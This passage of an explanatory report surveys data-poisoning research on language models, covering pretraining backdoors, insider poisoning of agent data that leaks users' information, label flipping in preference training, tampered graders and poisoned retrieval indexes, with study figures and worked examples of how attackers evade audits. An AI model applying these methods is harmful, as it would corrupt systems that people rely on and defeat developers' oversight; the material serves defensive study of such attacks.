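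| 100 million tokens (about 500,000 documents) | 0.1% | running a command, measured after all later training | at 4 billion parameters, 92.7% with the company name and 10.5% with the rare string |
| 500,000 tokens (2,500 documents) | 0.0005% | running a command, measured after all later training | at 4 billion parameters, 1.4% with the rare string |
| 50,000 tokens (250 documents) | 0.00005% | running a command, measured after all later training | at 4 billion parameters, 0% with the company name |

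The poisoned text reliably produced gibberish in the 420,000-token row, but in the 500,000-token row it produced a command on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each request. The command is a more specific behaviour than gibberish, and it had to survive three more stages of training. No experiment has yet separated the effects of these two differences.

The later team tried 250 documents in five runs with different models and triggers, and the command never appeared. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the later team's documents were much shorter and contained about an eighth as many tokens in total.

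The two studies also support different claims about scale. Souly and colleagues enlarged the model and its dataset together, so their result shows that more clean data doesn't protect a larger model from a simple backdoor. In the main runs of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, all three models trained on the same text, so the results show that a larger model retains more of what it learns from the same poison. They give little evidence on whether a larger dataset would dilute the poison.

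In a few extra runs, only one per setting, each model trained on a dataset matched to its size. In one of them, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 20.8% with the rare string after training on 50,000 poisoned documents. Models of that size averaged 4.0% in the main experiment, with ten times as many poisoned documents. These results vary too much to establish a threshold.

The largest model in either study had 13 billion parameters, a fortieth of the size in NIST's example. The trend gives no reason to expect bigger models to be safer, but how many documents it would take to plant a working command in one is unknown.

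### What an insider gains

A web poisoner has to produce far more than 250 documents to get 250 into a training run. If one page in a hundred survives collection, filtering and selection, the attacker needs 25,000. Someone inside the company developing the model can add the 250 directly, or tailor them to the filter. Banerjee describes a fictional 2028 attack that combines inside access with web poisoning. Spies steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company, work out how its filter chooses data, and then flood public code sites with poisoned code designed to pass. The spies never have to edit the company's dataset, so its records would show an ordinary collection of public code.

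An insider may also have access to private fine-tuning data, which outsiders can rarely touch. These datasets are smaller, and fewer training stages follow that could weaken the poison. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), from the software company ServiceNow and several Canadian universities, measured how few poisoned records it takes to corrupt an agent. Each training record lists what an agent saw at each step of a task and what it did next. The poisoned records contained a trigger followed by an action that sent the user's private information to the attacker.

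The attack's success rate rose sharply once the training data contained enough poisoned records. In a simulated shop's customer service, with 4,000 clean records, 40 poisoned records had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97.1%. For an agent that navigates websites, with about 45,000 clean records, fewer than 225 poisoned records had no effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. The poisoned agents completed as many ordinary tasks as cleanly trained ones, so a developer who monitored task performance would have concluded that the training had worked.

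Larger models were no safer either. With 200 poisoned records, the attack's success rate was 47% for a 3-billion-parameter model and above 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested how well four safety models could screen the records before training. In the shop setting, the best of them caught 7.8% of the poisoned records and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because customer service records are full of addresses and card numbers. A bank's records would cause the same problem. Many agents also send data to outside addresses as part of their normal work, so whether doing so is wrong depends on what the customer asked for.

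An outsider can also corrupt private training records if the developer collects them automatically. Developers often let a strong "teacher" agent work on its own and train a smaller agent on the records of its work. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and in the output of a tool that the teacher used, and the teacher followed some of them. Training on the teacher's records raised the share of tasks in which the smaller agents followed hidden instructions from 17% to 100% for shop tasks and from 41% to about 92% for web tasks.

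One screening model caught 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned web records in this test without any false alarms, a far better result than in the other tests. It would still have let more than 370 into the training run, above the 225 that had an effect when the researchers planted records directly.

Insiders can also choose when a model trains on the poison. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the run. The effect of examples at the start mostly faded as clean training continued. A hundred or more at the end worked well if the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if it shrank towards zero, as it does in many training runs. An insider who can see the learning-rate schedule can avoid placing poison where it would fail, while someone who poisons web pages has to accept whatever position the data loader assigns.

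The timing of the poison also affects how easily the backdoor is discovered. When poison was added late in pretraining, Pythia reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which a tester might find by accident. Further training on clean data quickly removed these false reactions but left most of the backdoor. An insider who wanted to avoid discovery might therefore add the poison early and accept a somewhat weaker effect.

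An attacker who fully controls a fine-tuning run has no reason to limit the number of poisoned examples. In the Linux kernel experiment by AISLE, 802 of about 2,500 training examples contained the extra line, and nearly as many were similar repairs to other software without it. All five models that the researcher altered added the line to all 613 kernel repairs in the test and to none of the other repairs. Each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours to train, for about $30. Few outsiders could supply a third of a developer's fine-tuning data, along with the contrasting examples that confine the backdoor to kernel repairs.

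### Poison that looks harmless

Most of the experiments above put the trigger and the bad behaviour in the same record, where a careful reader or a good filter might notice them. Several newer methods remove some or all of this evidence.

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful questions that ended with a trigger word, each paired with only the answer "Sure". The training data contained no harmful answers. When new harmful questions included the trigger, some of the models replied "Sure" and then answered in full. The effect appeared at about 50 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 10,000 examples and whether the model had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 usually stopped after "Sure", so the attack depends on how firmly the model learned to refuse before fine-tuning. A filter could also catch the harmful questions in the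 training data.

Subliminal learning can pass a trait from one model to another through text that contains nothing suspicious. Banerjee describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers alone, also came to prefer owls. This worked only when both started from the same base model. To use the method against an AI company, an attacker would have to get the company to train on text from a corrupted version of its own model, so the threat comes mostly from insiders.

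The condition is easier to meet in the bank's case if its supplier publishes the model's parameters. A data vendor could then fine-tune a copy to treat certain payments leniently, have it generate training examples and sell them to the bank. The owl experiment doesn't show whether such a specific behavior would transfer, or how well it would transfer if the bank mixed the examples with real records.

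With an inductive backdoor, a model learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither. In January 2026 the security writer Schneier wrote about several such experiments in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*. In one, researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. It then behaved as though it were in the 19th century, citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. In another, they fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner, without naming him. The model took on a Hitler persona and began to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

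The backdoor came from the *Terminator* films, in which the same character is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. The researchers trained a model only on the goals of the good version. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the killer's goals. The year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* needed examples of flawed code labelled 2024, whereas this model linked 1984 to the killer from its general knowledge. A reviewer who read every training record would have found nothing false or harmful.

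Such generalisation is hard to direct at a specific goal, because the attacker has to find a set of harmless facts that leads the model to one particular conclusion. The published examples rely on famous people and stories, and no famous story would lead a model to infer that it should approve payments to one merchant. Inductive backdoors therefore look more useful for changing a chatbot's general character than for stealing from a bank.

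### Suspected cases outside the laboratory

Real attempts to poison pretraining data are hard to confirm, because companies rarely publish what they trained on. The most widely cited example is Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles apparently written for web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed any model through training. Chatbots sometimes cite these sites, but they find them through web search, mostly when asked about narrow topics that reliable outlets haven't covered.

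The two best-known claims of successful poisoning both involve Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher who publishes jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules). *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, February 2025) reported that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, would drop its restrictions if a user asked it to behave like the models that Pliny had "liberated". This worked without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that the model had learned the behaviour from Pliny's GitHub collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

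The conclusion is plausible, since the collection was public and popular, but the evidence is thin. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator inferred what was in the training data from the model's answers, without seeing the data. Their report includes no comparison with similar prompts that leave out Pliny's name. A model with weak safety training might have complied with any request to act without restrictions, and a model whose training data included news about Pliny but not the collection could have inferred what the user wanted.

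They call the case data poisoning, which they define as adversaries "intentionally" putting malicious data into a training set. The case doesn't fit that definition, because they never say that Pliny posted the jailbreaks to corrupt future models. The stated purpose of such a collection is to let people use the prompts directly.

Pliny did claim a deliberate plan in a related case at about the same time. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to write obscene lyrics using text planted on the internet months earlier. But Pliny said the model found the text with its search tool while answering. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, told The Stack that he would classify this as indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that a model reads during use.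 He added that the same text could poison a later model trained on it.

Banerjee writes that xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from X full of Pliny's jailbreaks, and that a short message with Pliny's name was then enough to switch off the model's safety rules. He calls the backdoor inadvertent and says there is no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public sites. If he is right, people who were only sharing jailbreaks produced something that works like a backdoor, and an attacker could do the same on purpose.

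Banerjee doesn't describe a test that rules out other explanations. Grok can search X while it answers, so it may have looked up Pliny's posts, as Qwen did, rather than remembered them. An outsider could check this by repeating the message with search switched off. To prove that the posts caused the behaviour, xAI would have to train a comparison model without them.

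## False preference labels in chatbot training, from 2023

After pretraining, developers usually give a model preference training, which uses a new set of human labels that an attacker can falsify. A false label marks the worse of two replies as the one a person preferred.

### How a choice between two replies trains a chatbot

Annotators mark one reply in each pair as "chosen" and the other as "rejected", and the reward model learns from these marks to give any reply a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores, a and b:

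P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to change the phone number on an account. Reply A asks for proof of identity, and reply B makes the change without asking. Partway through training, the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, so the formula gives a 73% probability that a person prefers A. Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choice more probable, and the adjustment is larger when the formula gave that choice a low probability. If the annotator chose A, a full-sized training step widens the gap from 1 to 1.27, and the probability rises to 78%. If an attacker swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, the same step narrows the gap to 0.27, and the probability falls to 57%.

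With many votes on the same pair, the scores settle where the formula's prediction matches the split in the vote. If 90 of 100 annotators choose A, its score ends up ln(90/10), or about 2.2, above B's. An attacker who switches 41 of those 90 votes to B leaves 49 for A and 51 for B, and the reward model then favours B, the reply that skips the identity check.

Often only one annotator judges each comparison, so no majority vote can overrule a false label. In a public Anthropic dataset that many of the experiments below use, the person who wrote each prompt also judged the replies. Honest annotators can therefore counter a dishonest colleague's false labels only through their own labels on similar prompts.

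When developers train the chatbot on these scores, they also penalise it for drifting too far from the original model. In theory, training that balances the two perfectly multiplies the original model's odds of A over B by e^(gap/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.5, a gap of 2.2 multiplies those odds by about 81, and a gap of −2.2 divides them by about 81. So a modest error in the reward model can cause a large change in the chatbot.

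Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot without a reward model, making the chosen reply more probable and the rejected one less probable than in a frozen copy of the original. The formula is the same, but a reply's score is now how much more probable training has made it, on a logarithmic scale. A swapped label directly trains the chatbot to favour the worse reply.

### Corrupting the reward model and corrupting the chatbot

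Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who wants a trigger that unlocks harmful answers to any request in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. The annotator writes harmful requests containing the trigger and marks the more harmful reply as better. The researchers altered part of Anthropic's dataset, which has about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons, and measured how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer reply higher.

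| Comparisons poisoned | Safer reply wins, ordinary prompts | Safer reply wins, prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, made the reward model wrong more than half the time when the trigger was present. At 5%, its accuracy with the trigger was close to 27%, which is what a model that is normally right 73% of the time would score if all its judgements flipped. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall.

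The finished chatbot was harder to corrupt than the reward model. The trigger overrode its refusals only when about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, were poisoned. This was true of chatbots with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr suggest two reasons why this took ten times as many poisoned comparisons. First, the attacker labels replies for the reward model, but in the next stage the chatbot writes its own replies and the reward model scores them, so the chatbot has to produce a harmful reply before training can reinforce it. Second, preference training may tolerate false labels because honest annotators often disagree. The reward model's preference for harmful replies was also weaker when fewer comparisons were poisoned, which would reinforce those replies less.

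A poisoning rate of 3% was enough if the chatbot went through the second stage twice, or if all the poisoned prompts were about one topic, murder. The one-topic backdoor hardly worked on other topics. At 5%, with the poisoned prompts spread across topics, the trigger made the chatbot give harmful replies even on topics those prompts didn't cover.

Rando and Tramèr thought that corrupting 5% of the labels might be impractical for a real annotator. They also assumed that the developer used the same prompts in both stages and did not check the labels. An attacker who controls the pipeline faces fewer of these limits. A database administrator can swap 5% of the labels about as easily as 0.5%, and could add prompts with the trigger to the second stage. Filtering out harmful prompts wouldn't help the developer, because safety training needs them.

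DPO has no separate reward model, but experiments show a similar gap between how a chatbot ranks replies and what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons. The trained models gave the attacker's reply the higher probability on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but were much less reliable at writing such replies to new prompts. This may be because DPO only has to make one reply more probable than another, which can leave both improbable.

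An attacker who changes more than labels can succeed by poisoning less of the data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that answer questions about images. Imperceptible changes to the images in 2% of the preference data redirected the models' answers but largely preserved their behaviour on clean images. Checking the labels would miss the attack, and larger models weren't consistently safer.

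### Choosing which labels to swap

Rando and Tramèr mostly picked the comparisons to poison at random. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for the fewest label swaps that would produce a particular reward model. They assumed that the reward model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes only the weights.

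Suppose the only feature is length, in hundreds of words. In one pair the replies differ by 500 words, and in five other pairs they differ by 100. Swapping the first pair's label shifts the training total by 5, and so does swapping the labels of all five other pairs. The labels affect training only through this total, so both attacks produce the same reward model, and the attacker would choose the single swap. With thousands of features, the attacker has to match a total for each one, which leaves less freedom, but extra comparisons give more ways to reach the same totals. In Kusaka and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the number of swaps could be reduced once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

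They then tried the method on real language models trained with DPO, which changes the features as well as the weights. They started from an existing attack that swaps 5% of the labels to make a chatbot's replies longer, and used their method to reduce the number of swaps. The table shows how much longer the replies were than those of a chatbot trained on unaltered labels.

| Dataset | Model | Reduction in swaps | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, reduced attack |
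|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73,907 comparisons | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| 73,907 comparisons | Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| 73,907 comparisons | Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| 160,800 comparisons | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| 160,800 comparisons | Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| 160,800 comparisons | Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The method modestly reduces the number of labels the attacker swaps. On the larger dataset, the original attack swaps about 8,000 labels. The biggest reduction lowers this to about 5,600, but the attack loses half its effect. The method gave no reduction on a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than the models had features. The theory also assumes that the attacker can see all the data and can set the probability of each label, rather than only swap it or leave it alone.

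Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved that swapping a label in DPO always shifts the training gradient (the direction and size of the next adjustment) by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. In the identity-check example, an honest label moved the gap from 1 to 1.27 and a swapped one to 0.27, a difference of exactly 1. Had the gap started at 3, the results would have been about 3.05 and 2.05, again a difference of 1. An attacker can therefore work out the effect of every possible swap before training starts, and look for a set that adds up to the desired change.

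This also gives a minimum number of swaps, G/(2β), where G measures how strongly the honest data would pull the model away from the attacker's target and β controls how strongly each comparison counts. If G is 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 500 swaps. G adds up over all the comparisons, so collecting twice as many of the same kind roughly doubles the minimum. The minimum probably matters less for a backdoor, as in pretraining, because honest data hardly ever contain the trigger.

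The proof covers log-linear models, in which a reply's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. In a neural network, the effect of a swap changes as the model learns, so a plan made before training may not work. When developers use a separate reward model, the result covers only the training of that model. The experiments were small, using features from DistilBERT, a small language model whose parameters stayed frozen, and datasets of 50 and 401 comparisons with 7 and 10 planted swaps. These experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show that anyone could steer a working chatbot this way.

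Yang, Xu and Lai's *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) bases a defence on the same result. The developer estimates the largest number of labels an attacker could have swapped, then removes that many comparisons, choosing those where a swap would matter most. The developer doesn't need to work out which labels are false, but the method also removes some honest and informative comparisons. The guarantees again apply to log-linear models, and the tests on neural networks were small and preliminary.

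### A reward model that prefers harmful advice

Many developers download a finished reward model instead of training their own. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two leading open reward models on 1,000 comparisons from one field, either medicine or finance, with harmful advice marked as the better reply. They then tested the models on eight fields, including law, careers and home safety.

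Before the change, the model built on Llama never preferred the harmful advice in 799 test pairs. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful advice in 87.6% of them when the 1,000 comparisons were medical and in 97.6% when they were financial. The version trained on bad financial advice also preferred harmful medical advice 97% of the time. A bank that used this version to train its assistant would reward bad advice even on subjects the attacker's comparisons didn't cover.

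The corruption showed only weakly in standard tests. The model's overall score on RewardBench 2, a common benchmark for reward models, fell from 83.8% to about 79%, but the other, unaltered model scored only 77.9%. Someone choosing between the two by overall score would have picked the corrupted one. The model's safety score on the benchmark fell further, from 96.3% to 85.3% after the medical training, and a developer with the original scores could have noticed this.

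Another sign was that the gaps between the scores of good and bad replies shrank to less than a tenth of their former size. But they shrank almost as much when Puri and Prakash made a harmless change, training the model to prefer politer medical advice. Small gaps may therefore show that someone has retrained a reward model, but not why.

Chatbots trained on the same comparisons changed much less. DPO raised the share of pairs in which a Llama chatbot preferred the harmful reply from 24.8% to about 70%, and the share for a Qwen chatbot from 22.5% to about 30%. None of the chatbots' 800 answers to general questions counted as misaligned. This suggests that the reward model is easier to corrupt, but a chatbot trained on its scores might give harmful advice much less often than the reward model prefers it.

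### Ratings from ordinary users

Chatbot companies also train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders can add false labels. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a user who can only write prompts and rate the replies. The user can't submit a false answer as training data, so they write prompts that sometimes produce it and give it a thumbs-up when it appears. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these ratings mixed with ordinary feedback.

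With 200 of 2,000 examples poisoned, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model also wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

Adding ordinary feedback weakened the attack surprisingly little. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, probably because the ordinary ratings were about other things. Rando and Tramèr had concluded that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples, but their main experiments used a single dataset, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

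The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model mostly reverted to its earlier answers, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues mainly used a training method that learns from single ratings. They describe their results with DPO as comparable, but they report far lower figures for it, 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They tested only open-weight models, and a commercial provider might limit how much one account can influence training.

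Insecure code was probably easier to induce because the model could already write it, and the ratings only had to make it more common. The same may be true of the bank's assistant, which can skip an identity check without learning a new skill. Customers might even train it to do so without meaning harm, by upvoting the quicker reply.

### Automated graders

For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, developers often replace human preferences with a program that scores several of the model's answers, and training reinforces the best ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that an attacker who falsifies preference labels has no way into this kind of training, because it uses no such labels. That holds only if the developer runs the training centrally on trusted machines. Earlier work had already poisoned a version in which untrusted computers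 supplied the answers.

An attacker can also poison the tasks. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs about 200 poisoned samples, in which a harmful answer earns a reward and a refusal loses points. The grading program marks these tasks correctly by its rules, and the chatbot learns to stop refusing when the trigger appears.

An attacker who can edit the grading code doesn't need to poison the tasks. Suppose the bank trains its fraud model with a grader that gives one point when the model's verdict matches the investigator's. The attacker adds an exception so that "honest" always earns a point for payments to one merchant. If 90% of those payments are fraudulent, answering "fraud" earns 0.9 points on average and answering "honest" earns 1, so training will favour "honest" even though every payment record and label is correct. An audit of the data would find nothing wrong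 because the exception exists only in the code, and the attacker could remove it once training had finished.

Some developers use a language model as the grader and give it written instructions. The attacker would then only have to change a sentence in those instructions, for example so that the model gives lower scores to replies that delay a customer with questions about identity.

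## Corrupted reference documents, from 2024

A false document in the bank's policy library can change a chatbot's answer to the next question, whereas false preference labels change the chatbot only after another round of training. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, points out that the attacker needs access only to the documents. Deleting the document stops the false answers, unless the system has saved its contents somewhere else.

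### How a system looks up an answer

Software first splits each document into passages of, say, 100 words. A small neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system stores the vectors and passages in an index. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector, and the system ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the question's. It then pastes the top few, often five, into the model's input with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

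Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "Does a refund need an identity check?" becomes (0.6, 0.8), the bank's rule on refunds becomes (0.8, 0.6), and a notice about opening hours becomes (1, 0). A common way to compare two vectors is to multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The rule scores 0.96 and the notice 0.60, so the rule ranks first. But a passage that only repeated the question would score 1.00 and rank above the rule, although it contains no answer.

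A false document works only if it ranks high enough for the system to retrieve it and the model then bases its answer on it.

### PoisonedRAG

In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), each planted text had two parts. The first was a copy of the question the attacker wanted to corrupt, so that the system would retrieve the text. The second was about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that stated a false answer as fact, so that the model would repeat it. The attacker could not see the documents or query the model, and in the simpler version of the attack knew nothing about the encoder. The researchers planted five such texts for each of 100 questions in a database of 2,681,468 genuine Wikipedia texts, and the system retrieved five texts per question. They compared the method with texts that did only part of the job.

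| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A string optimised to force the false answer | 0% | 2% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The full method also worked on databases of 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, with success rates of 99% and 91%. Across all three databases and eight language models, the rate never fell below 88%. On a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages, it was between 94% and 100%. Database size made little difference because the planted texts only have to outrank passages that closely match the question.

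Zou and colleagues also tested defences, but rewording each question before the search lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87%. Looking for unnatural text didn't help much either, because GPT-4 wrote the planted text fluently. The attack succeeded less often, on 52% to 72% of questions, against an agent that searched in several steps.

### When true documents compete

In PoisonedRAG, five planted texts could fill all five places in the model's input, so the input often contained no true answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that such attacks work only when the retrieved texts include more false ones than correct ones. It proposes CorruptRAG, an attack whose passages describe the true answer as outdated and the false one as current.

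*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on the original databases and on versions with more passages containing the correct answer. The table shows attack success rates on two of the datasets for the stronger version of CorruptRAG.

| Dataset | Correct passages | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | original | 62% | 88% |
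| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | more added | 11% | 50% |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | many more added | 3% | 20% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | original | 81% | 96% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | more added | 30% | 66% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | many more added | 8% | 44% |

PoisonedRAG scored 62% here on the dataset where it had originally scored 97%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the language model and its settings. In the original Natural Questions database, most searches found only one correct passage, and a bank's library is probably more like that than like the enlarged versions. Keeping a library tidy by stating each rule only once may even help an attacker, because searches then find fewer correct passages to compete with a false one.

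Zhang and colleagues also ran the attacks on ten models that were new in early 2025. All were vulnerable, though Anthropic's Claude was much more resistant than the others. The attacks worked less well in longer conversations, because the system rewrites each question based on the earlier conversation, and the planted text then matches it less closely.

Ordinary document processing can also hinder an attacker. *Confundo* (2026) found that earlier attacks worked only when a document was short enough that the system didn't split it. Splitting a longer document can presumably separate the false claim from the words that get it retrieved.

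*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed the attacker only one document per question. Each document acknowledges the old answer, invents events that overturned it and names several authorities that supposedly accept the new one. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset and model. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the collections held 115 to 9,139 genuine passages instead of millions. The lowest rates, 61% to 63%, came from the largest collection. The experiment is a poor guide to attacks on a web search engine, but a bank's policy library may well be that small.

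### Controlling the index

Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker can add documents but cannot delete or change genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues say it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can alter the retrieval model. Someone with write access to the bank's index can do all of these things.

Suppose three passages in the library require an identity check for every refund. For a typical question about refunds, these passages score 0.90, 0.87 and 0.85, and no other passage scores above 0.60. The attacker wants the assistant to answer that refunds under $1,000 need no check.

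An outsider might get one false passage into the library through a supplier's document feed. If it scores 0.95, it ranks first, but the model also sees all three true passages. To outnumber them, the outsider needs three false passages that score above 0.85. These would push out the lowest-ranked true passage, leaving three false passages and two true ones. An attacker who controls the index has easier options than the outsider, who has to write the false passages without seeing any scores.

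| Change to the index | What the model receives | What still looks right |
|---|---|---|
| Add a false passage and delete the three true ones | one rule on refunds, the false one | the original policy documents |
| Add a false passage and retrieve one passage instead of five | the false rule alone | every genuine passage |
| Add a false passage and credit it to the compliance department | both rules, with the false one better sourced | the wording and ranking of the true passages |
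| Rewrite the stored text of all three passages but keep their vectors | the false rule, three times | the original documents, the vectors and the ranking |

With the last change, the attacker does not have to make the altered passages outrank others, because the system still finds them by the vectors computed from the true rule. An index is usually a separate copy of the documents, so an employee who opens the policy on the bank's internal website would still read the correct version.

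*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested source labels by giving 13 models conflicting facts credited to different kinds of source, such as governments and newspapers. The models followed a highly consistent order of credibility. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could overturn that order, so an attacker who couldn't change a document's label might get the same result by adding several copies of the document. The test used multiple-choice questions about invented facts, and a model might treat a company's policies differently.

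With the false rule in place, a thief who has taken over a customer's account asks for a $900 refund to a new card. The employee asks the assistant, which replies that no check is necessary and cites a bank document. The model's hash, the system prompt, the fraud threshold and the safety filter all match what the bank approved. The reply also matches the passages the model received, so a test that compares answers with retrieved text would pass it.

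The attacker can also hide the change by undoing it. If the attacker inserts the false rule on Friday evening and removes it on Monday morning, an investigator who repeats the question later that day gets the correct answer. Without a record of what the system retrieved on Saturday, the investigator may conclude that the model made something up. Restoring the correct rule fixes future answers but doesn't recover refunds already paid.

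Some attackers may want a system to give no answer. Zhang and colleagues tested planted texts that make a system reply "I don't know". One method succeeded on 85% of questions with the original Natural Questions database, but on only 3% after the researchers added some correct passages. Someone who controls the index could get much the same result by deleting the relevant passages.

### Planted pages on the open web

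Chatbots that search the web use a library to which anyone can add. The best-known test of what that allows concerns Russia's Pravda network.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. They asked each chatbot three questions about each claim, one neutral, one that assumed the claim was true, and one designed to elicit misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and the rest did neither.

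Only 56 answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites, and some of those refuted the claim. At least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a claim therefore had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, and Pravda mostly republishes material from elsewhere, so the one-third figure is a better measure of how often chatbots repeated Russian disinformation than of Pravda's influence.

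Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. They also objected that it counted some answers as disinformation even though those answers had flagged the claim. Sadeghi told DW that the neutral and leading prompts had also produced misinformation.

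Alyukov and colleagues then ran their own test on April 22, 2025. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, repeating each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the disinformation. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those answers used the links to support a false claim. All the links came from questions about narrow claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came from the three questions on widely covered topics.

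They concluded that the cause was a shortage of reliable coverage, which they call a data void, and found little evidence of successful manipulation. When a chatbot finds no better source, it retrieves what is there. This fits the laboratory results, in which planted texts did best when few correct ones competed. But a data void doesn't explain why somebody published the page, and an attacker could look for voids to fill. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. Their 416 answers come from only 13 questions, so the 5% figure would change with a different choice of questions.

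*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), shows how much the choice of questions matters. GDI deliberately asked about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%, though many of these answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers (28% of those that repeated it), and Mistral in about a third (48%). Blocking 191 sites removed nearly all of them from Claude's search results but hardly changed how many answers agreed with the claim, perhaps because the same claims appear on other sites.

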